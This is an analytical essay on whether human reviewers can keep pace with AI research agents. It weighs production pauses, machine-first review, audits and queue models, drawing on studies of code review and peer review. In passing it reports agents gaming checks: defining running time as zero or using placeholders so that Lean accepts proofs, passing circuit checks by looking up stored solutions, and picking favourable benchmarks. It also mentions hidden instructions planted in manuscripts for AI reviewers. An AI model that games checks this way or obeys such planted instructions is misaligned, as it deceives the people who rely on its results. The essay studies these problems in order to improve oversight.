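Recent work on automated safety research has mostly addressed problems where people can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can detect, and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Even for those ten failures, the measurements are only proxies for how a model would behave in use.

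The main obstacle may also lie outside both the agents and the reviewers' understanding. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It rejects the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable, which some forecasters have used to predict a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which most alignment work will happen.

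This claim is about alignment research in general, not review, but it suggests another condition for a useful pause. If nobody at a company has the authority to act on a reviewer's doubts, the company will gain little from giving the reviewer another month. Institutions take time to build, so the paper's argument could support slowing down if people use the time to build them.

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that human judgement is in short supply. In his view, AI is rapidly taking over the technical work, while people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which directions matter. He wrote in March 2026 that AI could suggest ways to make a concern precise but could not yet replace the person who judges whether a suggestion captures the right concern, and that this was unlikely to change within 18 months. If he is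 right, extra hours are very valuable to the few senior researchers who have this judgement, but would achieve much less if given to a large number of less experienced reviewers.

### Ways to bring the work within reach

People who think reviewers can learn to check work they cannot currently follow often propose splitting it into parts that people can check. This is one form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to extend what people can evaluate. In a debate, for instance, two agents argue for opposite answers until they reach a single disputed step, which a person judges. If every part is small enough, people can check a task nobody could follow as a whole by answering a long list of questions. Reviewers would then lack only time, which a pause would give them.

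This only works if each part is easier to judge than the whole and people can reliably combine the answers. Formal proofs meet both conditions, but Bowkis and colleagues say that safety assessments may meet neither. One part of an assessment might be judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the model the developer wants to deploy, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten papers, and no existing method combines them well.

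Carlsmith similarly doubts that a huge team of average online crowd workers could evaluate new string theory, even if someone divided up the task and AIs debated the difficult points. But he adds that, for now, reviewers only need to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which seems to him substantially easier than judging vastly superhuman research.

Agents could also explain their work better. Developers could require them to point out the important decisions in a project, so that reviewers know where to look. Bowkis and colleagues go further and suggest that an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, short enough for people to check. A separate agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the condensed version, which would score higher the more accurate those predictions were.

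Explanations help only if they reveal what a result depends on, and if reviewers find correct explanations more convincing than incorrect ones. If developers train agents to write explanations that people like, the explanations will have the same problem as the research. The scoring method doesn't rely on human approval, but it rewards a summary for matching the original papers, even if they are wrong. If all the papers relied on a false theory, a summary that relied on it too could score highly, though reviewers would be more likely to notice the theory in three studies than in three hundred.

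The remaining reply is that reviewers can learn, since a person who can't follow a method today may understand it after six months of study. This assumes that humans can understand the material, that the pause lasts long enough, and that reviewers find out when they have judged wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to help but probably not enough, because they consider human judgement fundamentally limited. They also propose ways to test better review methods. Researchers could give people finished projects whose answers are known, or tasks that are hard for them but easy for a specialist. Another team could use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and see which errors reviewers catch. Such tests would give reviewers the feedback that safety research normally lacks.

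Learning to follow the work also gets harder as agents do more of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that automating routine tasks weakens people's ability to check the results, because people gain that ability by doing such tasks themselves. In the model, checking also produces training data that helps the agents improve. Reviewers could therefore spend a pause learning to follow one generation of agents while their corrections help to train another that they cannot follow when production resumes.

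## The view that research should continue and most review should pass to machines

If each new generation of agents is harder to follow than the last, a pause gives reviewers time but no lasting way to cope. Some researchers conclude that the agents should keep working and machines should do most of the reviewing. Gusev and Bernal Neira hold this view even though their own backlog would take them months to read. They want people to run agents over whole fields while other agents check the results as they appear.

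### Why they expect people to fall behind

Their case against pausing starts from the claim that nobody can control how fast research is produced. Anyone with a subscription can start a run like theirs, and the price of a given level of capability has fallen about five- to tenfold a year on the benchmarks where researchers have measured it. A group that stops its agents leaves the work to others. Slowing everyone down would require all of them to agree, and the two authors see no reason why anyone would seek such an agreement in a field such as pure mathematics, where correct results do little harm.

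This argument is weaker for AI research. The Purdue runs needed only one machine, but training and testing the largest models takes computing power that few companies have. Gusev and Bernal Neira themselves say that restrictions could work on some targets, including the largest computations and the few developers who run the most capable models. A company can also stop its own agents even if its rivals continue.

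They also argue that "keeping up and staying in control are different things". No chess player can follow a modern chess program, yet people still decide what chess programs are used for. In research, they think control requires people who set the goals of a run and can stop it, and enough experts to audit a sample of results and notice errors that many results share. It also requires restrictions on results that could do harm, and ways to trust a result without understanding it. The comparison with chess is limited, as they acknowledge, because nothing important depends on who wins. People also can't see whether a new model is honest as easily as they can see who won a game.

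Supporters of this view also doubt that a human signature protects anyone. When a result took months to produce, people could hardly sign off on more work than they understood. Now they can approve far more than they have read, and "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review". Pausing production could make this worse, since a company waiting to restart its agents has a reason to want quick approvals.

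### Machine checks, agent review and human judgment

Gusev and Bernal Neira want each field to decide which results it will accept on machine checks alone, which it will accept on agent review, and which it won't build on until a person has understood them. Fields would revise these decisions as the evidence changed. If audits showed that agents judged a kind of result no worse than people did, the field could stop requiring a person to read each one, and it would restore the requirement if a later audit showed agents doing worse. Some software teams already work in a similar way, with people reviewing only the changes they consider risky.

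Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes a similar division, in which machines check everything, people inspect random samples and flagged items, and high-stakes claims get full human review. Mo would also set checkpoints at which an agent must wait for a person, such as when it moves from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis, or after a certain number of computing hours. Each checkpoint in effect pauses production on a single project, so handing most review to machines doesn't rule out pauses.

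The strongest machine check is a formal proof. If Lean accepts a proof that uses no unproved assumptions, the formal statement follows from its definitions unless Lean's small checking program is wrong. Nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof. People check proofs less reliably. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010, and researchers used it widely for thirteen years before someone found a gap in the proof. Checking a new proof in Lean exposed further small imprecisions.

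Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the researcher meant, and agents sometimes exploit this. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 research swarm in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. For instance, an agent asked to prove that an algorithm is fast could define its running time as zero. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because the model had used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. The placeholder is easy to catch, since Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. But that list doesn't reveal misleading definitions, so a person or another agent still has to compare the definitions with the claim.

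Formal proofs help only where researchers can state the claim as mathematics, such as a bound on an algorithm's running time. Much of the backlog in AI research would depend on agent review because it involves claims that researchers can't state this way, such as the claim that a new training method makes models more honest.

### The case for machine-first review

AI conferences face the same choice, because they receive more papers than their reviewers can handle well. *Let Papers Flow* (2026), a position paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues against limiting submissions because caps discourage replications, negative results and small corrections, which improve the scientific record and which AI has made easy to produce. It proposes instead that software make a first pass, extracting each paper's main claims, looking for missing comparisons, running the code, grouping related papers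 and recommending which ones an expert should read. People would still make the final decisions.

The paper also gives a formula for when the first pass is worth its cost. Suppose an ordinary human review takes *h* hours, and a paper that the software passes to an expert takes *H* hours, which is longer because the software passes on the difficult cases. An hour of reviewing is worth *w*, the software costs *m* per paper, and its mistakes cost *L* per paper on average. Machine-first review is then cheaper if the share of papers that go to experts, *p*, satisfies

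*p* < *h*/*H* − (*m* + *L*)/(*H* × *w*)

Suppose, as an invented example, that *h* is 10 hours, *H* is 20 hours, *w* is 100 dollars and *m* is 20 dollars. If the software wrongly clears 1% of papers and each such error costs 10,000 dollars, *L* is 100 dollars, and machine-first review is cheaper as long as fewer than 44% of papers need an expert. If each error costs 100,000 dollars, as an undetected flaw in safety research easily could, the limit falls below zero and machine-first review costs more even if no paper needs an expert.

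But the formula counts the software's mistakes and not those of human reviewers. If people would wrongly clear the same 1% of papers, the errors cancel out and the limit returns to 49%. When errors have large consequences, the choice between people and machines therefore depends mostly on who misses more of the serious ones.

Liu and Tan (2026) go further in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, arguing that peer review will collapse without AI reviewers. In their mathematical model, authors submit a paper if the expected reward outweighs the effort of submitting. When there are too many papers, reviewers become less accurate and weak papers have a better chance of acceptance. More authors then submit weak papers, which makes the overload worse. As AI makes papers easier to write, submissions rise slowly at first, but once the effort falls below a certain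 level, nearly everyone submits.

| Scenario in the model | Share of authors who submit | Average quality of accepted papers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 53% | 0.447 |
| Much cheaper writing, slightly less accurate review | 99.9% | 0.346 |
| Slightly cheaper writing, much more accurate review | 46% | 0.481 |
| Cheaper writing and more accurate review | 70% | 0.422 |

Once the system has collapsed, even doubling the number of papers reviewers can handle does not restore it. The extra capacity eases the overload, but submitting is so easy that reviewers' ordinary inaccuracy still makes weak papers worth submitting. Recovery requires roughly halving that inaccuracy.

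The model does not include a pause, but it suggests that one would usually fail. Reviewers would clear the queue, and the same incentives would fill it again when submissions reopened. The one exception is that under some conditions the model has both a healthy and a collapsed state, and a pause might then be enough to move the system back to the healthy one.

The spiral applies less well to a company's research agents, which produce results because someone told them to, whatever the chances of approval. The nearest equivalent would be employees submitting weaker agent results because overworked reviewers approve almost anything. Liu and Tan also assume that AI can make review more accurate. Their model shows how valuable that would be, but the assumption itself has to be tested on AI reviewers.

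### How well agents review research

Agents don't have to be perfect reviewers to match people, who miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in manuscripts. Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in their corpus before a person had looked. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show who reviews better, because no one independently reviewed the same material without the agents' help.

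The research they cite suggests that agents are best at checks with a definite answer. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Automated verifiers caught nearly all the planted execution failures when they could read the logs, but they caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents that reviewed student projects reliably found technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

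In the experiment where human experts rejected both of an agent's papers, Kirgis and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on open-ended AI research. The agent could send its drafts to three outside AI review tools and to a second agent, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the second agent never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. One expert objected that the first agent had tried a few signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed, and the AI review made much the same point.

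The agent made poor use of this criticism. The reviews listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agent added caveats and narrowed its claims when it should have redesigned the experiments. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. A person who read the same reviews might have stopped the project early, so agent review could save people time even if agents can't act on it well.

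It is less clear whether the AI reviewers could recognize good work. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. A proper test would mix sound and flawed papers and count the flaws reviewers miss and the sound work they reject.

The evidence is stronger on what happens when people hand the checking over to AI. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published results in social science. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it do the checking with only minimal guidance. Teams without AI and AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about equally often, and substantially more often than AI-led teams.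 Teams without AI found the most major errors. AI-assisted teams found significantly fewer, but still 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* appeared in a journal in 2026, but the working paper came out in January 2025, so the study used models from 2024 or earlier. Agents have since become much better at reproducing results. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computations. On its hardest tasks, no agent scored above 21% in 2024, but a newer model had reached 78% by late 2025. The study's finding about major errors may have held up better, because an agent can rerun an analysis successfully without noticing that it was the wrong analysis.

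### Why more agent reviewers add little

If one agent misses an error, another might catch it. If nine reviewers each missed 30% of flaws independently, all nine would miss the same flaw only about twice in 100,000 cases. But models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much this matters by asking nine models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

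The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. A panel of *k* judges is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent votes, where *r* is that average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If nine agent reviewers of research were likewise worth only about two independent ones, and each missed 30% of flaws, roughly 9% of flaws would get past all of them.

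The nine models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged sentences rather than research, and they are no longer the newest. Some of their "errors" may also have been defensible disagreements with the human majority. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors. At Purdue, agents running one company's model checked work by another company's model, which Gusev and Bernal Neira say reduces the correlation without removing it. Reruns, formal proofs and human readers add more independence than another model does.

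Agents can also learn what reviewers score highly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 sources in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* and concluded that tests of AI reviewers can overstate their reliability once authors can query the reviewers and adapt. Some public manuscripts have contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and experiments show that authors can use repeated feedback to raise a paper's score without improving its evidence.

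When the Purdue agents wrote papers, five fresh reviewers examined each stage, and the cycle repeated until no major issue remained. A draft could pass because the agents had fixed its problems or because they had learned, without any intent to deceive, to phrase it in a way that raised fewer objections. Repeated revision doesn't always lead to approval, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied revised many times without satisfying their own reviewer. A final check by a reviewer whose feedback the agents have never seen would help distinguish real improvement from better phrasing.

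### Who checks the reviewers

If agents review other agents' work, someone still has to know whether the reviewing agents are reliable. Asking a third agent raises the same question about that agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose audits: experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. Manufacturers already use sampling to control the quality of goods they can't inspect one by one. The experts' workload would depend mainly on the size of the sample and the depth of each check, not on the size of the backlog.

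Mo also thinks agents can't be trusted the way human reviewers can, because they have no careers to lose, nobody can meaningfully punish them, and their explanations may not reflect how they reached a judgment. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that a measured error rate is better evidence than a reputation, which people rarely check. Responsibility would stay with the person or institution that acts on the review, as it does with a journal editor today. Their reply about error rates is a good one if the audit is accurate, since an accurate audit would reveal an unreliable reviewer even if nobody could punish it.

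An accurate audit requires access to more than the finished papers. Mo cites an evaluation that found faults in two systems that automate research, such as choosing favorable benchmarks and letting test data leak into training. Readers could easily miss these faults in the final paper, and finding them required the logs and code.

It also requires experts who can recognize the errors, as they usually can in code, proofs and routine experiments. But if experts can't tell whether an honesty test measures honesty, they may approve the same flawed claims as the agents did, which would make the published error rate misleadingly low. Where no right answer is available, Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing reviews with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers replicated or used the result. But when a review concerns the safety of a powerful model, the later outcome might be the accident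 that the review was supposed to prevent.

Audits are still limited by what experts can understand, which also weakens a production pause, but they make better use of experts' time. A specialist with a month to spare could study a few sampled results closely instead of skimming hundreds, while the agents kept working. However, the findings go out of date with each new model, so a company that changes models every few months would have to keep paying for new audits.

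### What should still wait for a person

Gusev and Bernal Neira do not want people to use everything that passes agent review, since a result can be dangerous because it is correct. In one case they describe, researchers had a drug-discovery model seek toxicity instead, and it proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. A review that checks only whether results are correct, new and useful would not stop such work. They also worry that a blind spot in a few popular models could spread through an entire field, and that a field which stops training experts won't be able to replace them quickly when it needs them.

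Where the stakes are high, supporters of this view want regulators, journals and engineers to be able to refuse to rely on a result that nobody understands. They accept that work will then move more slowly than the agents make possible, and think the delay is worth it. They oppose slowing the production of research, but they still want people to delay the use of some results in AI development, where they think losing control would do the most harm.

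They admit that such a rule binds only those who accept it and that competition makes it harder to follow. The rule is also hard to reconcile with their wish to let anyone build on unreviewed results, published with labels showing which checks were done. A label may be enough warning for a result in optimization theory, but once a method for making AI systems more capable is public, its developers can no longer stop others from using it.

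A company could combine agent review with a hold on some results. Agents would check everything, people would audit a sample, and results that affect the training or safety assessment of the next model would wait until a person understood them. As those results piled up, managers would face growing pressure to accept agent review as good enough.

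## Whether output grows faster than reviewers can clear it

That pressure builds only if the agents produce results faster than reviewers can check them. If the agents produce *L* results per day and reviewers can check *M* per day (the clearance rate), then whenever *L* is larger than *M*, the backlog grows by *L* − *M* results each day the agents run. *L* and *M* also determine how long a production pause has to last.

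### How long a pause has to be

Suppose the agents run for *R* days and the reviewers work throughout. When the agents stop, (*L* − *M*) × *R* results are waiting. The reviewers then clear *M* a day, so the pause has to last

(*L* − *M*) × *R* / *M* = *R* × (*L*/*M* − 1) days

A run of *R* days and the pause after it take *R* × *L*/*M* days in total, so the agents can run for *M*/*L* of the time. Shorter runs need shorter pauses, but this fraction stays the same.

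Over one cycle the agents produce *L* × *R* results in *R* × *L*/*M* days, an average of *M* a day. A cap of *M* results a day would allow the same output, and reviewers could check each result soon after it came in. With pauses, the queue grows to (*L* − *M*) × *R* results before it shrinks again, so on average about half that many are waiting. A pause therefore does no more to shorten the average queue than a cap would.

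But a cap at *M* only stops a backlog from growing. If *B* results are already waiting, a pause clears them in *B*/*M* days, and no cap can clear them faster. This is a reason to pause once to clear the backlog, then cap output.

The cap would have to be a little below *M*, because results arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others, so delays become serious before output overtakes the reviewers. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals and random review times, a result takes an average of 1/(*M* − *L*) days to get through. If the reviewers can clear 10 results a week and 8 arrive, the average is half a week. It rises to one week if 9 arrive and to two weeks if 9.5 do.

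### The Purdue backlog as an example

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated months of reviewing by assuming that each of the 53 items would take one person three working days. The total is 159 working days, which they think is more likely too low than too high. Suppose the agents had needed 20 working days to produce the items and one reviewer had started on the first day. Then *L* is 2.65 items a day, *M* is one third of an item a day, and *L*/*M* is about 8. About 46 items are waiting when the agents stop, and the pause has to last 139 working days. In the long run, the agents could work about one day in eight.

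The next pause would be longer if the agents became faster during this one. If they produced twice as much per day after the restart, another 20-day run would yield 106 items and require a pause of 298 working days. After a further doubling, the pause would be 616 working days. Such a doubling during a pause is quite possible. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and 139 working days is between six and seven months. Agents that got their share of the new capacity could nearly double their output even if the models didn't improve.

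The length of the first pause also depends heavily on how many reviewers there are and how long they take. The table gives that length in working days for the same 53 items and 20-day run.

| Working days per item | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 4 reviewers | 8 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 7 | none | none |
| 3 | 139 | 60 | 20 | none |
| 10 | 510 | 245 | 113 | 46 |

Eight reviewers taking three days per item would need no pause at first, but would need one of about 20 days once output doubled. The table also assumes that any reviewer can check any item. At Purdue, the two authors specialized only in optimization, so extra people from the other fields would have helped most.

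Letting some results go without human review would avoid the pause without adding reviewers. If a share *s* of the results needs a person, *s* × *L* results join the queue each day, and the reviewers keep up as long as *s* is no larger than *M*/*L*. In the example, that limit is about one result in eight, or six or seven of the 53. If output doubled, it would be one in sixteen. The rest would rely on machine checks and agent review, so a lot depends on which results people choose to review.

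Gusev and Bernal Neira mention ScientistTwo, an automated research system that produced 86 papers. Its builders assessed the papers mainly with AI reviewers, and people read 33 of them.

### What happened when companies wrote more code

Nobody has published *L* and *M* for a company's AI research. Software development has much better records because companies log every pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

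*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at one mid-sized software company, who made 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the engineers reached it in the tenth month.

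By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became shallower. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting as before.

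Those three commented reviews a month are probably the closest thing to a measured clearance rate at a fixed depth of review, and the number did not rise. Combining the growth in pull requests with the fall from 39% to 21% suggests that people commented on about two thirds more pull requests in total, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. So the company increased the amount of careful review by adding reviewers, apparently without each reviewer doing more of it.

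The company eventually shortened its queue. Among the pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak and more than 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, mainly because a growing share of them received no comments from a person.

Skipping human review may have done little harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. If that is right, many of the changes never needed a person's comments, which supports reviewing only some of them. But the share of undone changes is a crude measure of quality, because it doesn't count defects that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain.

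Across many companies, output has grown less, but reviewers have still fallen behind. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University used data on more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies, from 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes at each company when it adopted AI tools with changes at companies that adopted them at other times, as TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains. After coding agents arrived, pull requests rose by 23%, and the average time to review and merge one rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often and wrote 35% more comments per pull request. The share of employees who reviewed code grew by 14%, but the companies did not complete measurably more features.

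The number of pull requests rose 23% and the number of reviewers rose 14%, so each reviewer had only about 8% more pull requests. In the simple queue model, if a reviewer is already busy 80% of the time, this increase makes the average turnaround about 46% longer. This is close to the measured 49%, though partly by luck, since the reviewers were also sending more work back, which takes time too.

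Reviewers at these companies mostly became slower, while those at the company He and colleagues studied mostly became less thorough. A manager who looked only at the length of the queue would notice the slowdown but miss the drop in thoroughness.

Review also shows signs of thinning in the projects closest to automated AI research. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analyzed open-source AI projects at 224 organizations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before, but wrote fewer than half as many comments per 1,000 lines. On pull requests with signs of AI use, the comment rate fell to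 36% of its 2024 level.

For 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, mostly with automation, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to below 30%, though the drop is smaller among projects that were active throughout. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to say, but reviewers were probably less careful with so much more code.

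Bodkin and colleagues believe that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before agents produce anything experts can't understand. If so, today's backlog is mainly due to a shortage of time, and a pause helps. But reviewers who stop reading because they have no time may later find that they can no longer follow the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive.

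Agents that stick to small, well-defined changes might burden reviewers less than their total output suggests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from every agent it covers were merged faster on average than those from people, perhaps because they were narrower in scope. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments, so the speed doesn't seem to come from reviewers ignoring them. After adjusting for size and author, however, He and colleagues found that pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

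How fast output is growing depends on what one counts. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to IT Brew, agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%. Counting only pull requests could understate the growth in reviewers' work, because each one may now contain far more code.

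### Submissions to journals

Scientific publishers face a slower version of the same problem. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20%, from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. Springer Nature's grew by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. The preprint server arXiv received 284,486 papers in 2025, up 14.3% from 248,823. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4–6% a year. A total that grows 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, compared with less than four years at 20%.

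AI probably accounts for some of this growth, since Achim cites an estimate that researchers who adopted language models wrote 24–89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and circumstances. But one year of growth doesn't show how much AI contributed, and publishers were already growing quickly before then.

Editors are also finding it harder to recruit reviewers. In one major submission system, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number of acceptances hardly changed. The lower acceptance rate therefore seems to reflect more requests from editors rather than less work by reviewers. Much of this change happened before AI could write a paper.

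In Achim's mathematical model, making research easier to produce can reduce the supply of reviewers. Editors can't observe a paper's quality directly, so they judge it partly by its scope, because ambitious work takes more effort and weaker researchers find it hard to imitate. AI makes imitation easier. Editors then have to spend more of their reviewers' time on weak papers, reviewers find the work less worthwhile, and some stop volunteering. Beyond a certain point, both the time reviewers offer and the amount of verified knowledge stop growing and may fall, even if editors make the best possible decisions. If editors could see quality directly, making research easier would never reduce either one.

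A company pays its reviewers, so they are less likely to withdraw. But they too could once assume that a thorough, ambitious write-up had taken someone a lot of work. If agents can produce one for any result, reviewers lose a quick way to decide what deserves their time, and *M* may fall just as *L* rises.

Researchers who use AI themselves also have more to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among the respondents who said AI saved them time, 46% spent over a quarter of that time checking what the AI had produced. Checking therefore uses up part of the gain, but the survey doesn't show that it uses up all of it. The scientists estimated their own time, and such estimates are often unreliable.

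### Why the amount of text is misleading

Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents write about ten thousand times as many words in a day as 1,000 people can read. He assumes that the agents have enough computing power to run their experiments and that others use the capacity when some are waiting. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing capacity, he expects the ratio to reach about a million to one by 2030.

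But most of that text is reasoning that reviewers can skip, and the finished result can be far shorter. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, on the order of 100 billion words, and a 166-page report. At 500 words a page, the report has roughly one word for every million the agents produced. Lermen's ratio for 2030 therefore did not prevent mathematicians from getting something short enough to read.

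But short texts can still take a long time to review, and mathematicians had not finished checking those 166 pages when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about them. At Lermen's reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person could read the Purdue corpus's 1,700 pages in about 57 hours, or a little over seven working days, but the estimate for checking the 53 items was 159 days. Multiplying the number of results by the days each one takes to check is therefore a better guide to review time than the amount of raw text, which greatly overstates how much people have to read, or the page count of the finished work, which greatly understates how long they need.

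If reviewers distrust a write-up and have to go back through the logs, a result that should have taken three days could take weeks.

### What could let reviewers catch up

In the Purdue example, output is about 8 times what reviewers can clear, and that ratio would have to fall to 1 before they could do without pauses. No single improvement is likely to achieve that, but several together might come close. If a fifth of the items were duplicates or already known, the pause would shrink from 139 working days to 107. Either doubling the number of reviewers or halving the time each item takes would alone cut it to about 60. With all three changes, it would last 12 days.

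Agents can find many of the duplicates themselves. At Purdue, agents searched the literature, found that some of their results were already known, and set these aside. A similar search across a company's own research would be useful, since several groups of agents may be working on the same question independently.

Adding reviewers can also work for a while. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions to its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people in response (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The number of committee members per paper therefore rose by half. It would be hard to do that again, because the submissions came from 75,000 authors and the committee was already more than a third as large as that group. Early-career researchers,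 who do much of the reviewing in academia, are also already overburdened.

The AAAI also tried AI review, and its system wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. Every paper still got at least two human reviews, so the AI reviews added information without reducing anyone's workload. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey said an AI review had changed their evaluation, and more than half said it had not.

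An AI reviewer saves time only if it is good enough to replace some human reading. Verma led a study in which six OpenAI models judged 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. A reviewer that accepts almost everything empties the queue without screening out weak papers, though newer models may be stricter.

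Software developers widely use AI to review code, but so far it has not solved the problem of keeping up. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's data used some form of AI review by March 2026, but agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests to look at first. The study found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up. The interviews suggest that people use these tools because they already have too much to review.

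Machine checks may offer more, at least in fields where computers can test most results. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight trials of agent research on chip-design software, where a program can often check whether a new circuit does the same thing as the old one. In one trial, an agent's optimizer passed hundreds of such checks by looking up stored solutions. The circuits worked, but the general method the agent claimed to have found did not exist. This was discovered only when someone tried inputs that were not in the store.

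Zhu and colleagues also found that agents can check too much. In one project, a quarter of the human interventions they examined were attempts to stop needless reviews and procedures. They concluded that a check is useful if its outcome could change what happens next. Reviewers could clear work faster by dropping checks that fail this test, with little loss of safety.

Better agents would also help if their work needed fewer corrections. Chen and Stratton think this could shrink much of the bottleneck in software, though Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) notes that their data don't show it yet. But the remaining errors would probably be harder to spot.

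All of these improvements have to keep pace with output, which may double again within months. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that when one stage of a software project becomes much faster, "you need to throttle input." A company that runs its own research agents can do this more easily than a journal, because it decides how much they submit. It could give each team a fixed number of reviewer hours and let the agents spend the rest of their time testing their results, discarding the weak ones and submitting the best. The agents would then have to be good at judging which results are worth a person's time.

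## Whether more time makes human reviewers better at finding errors

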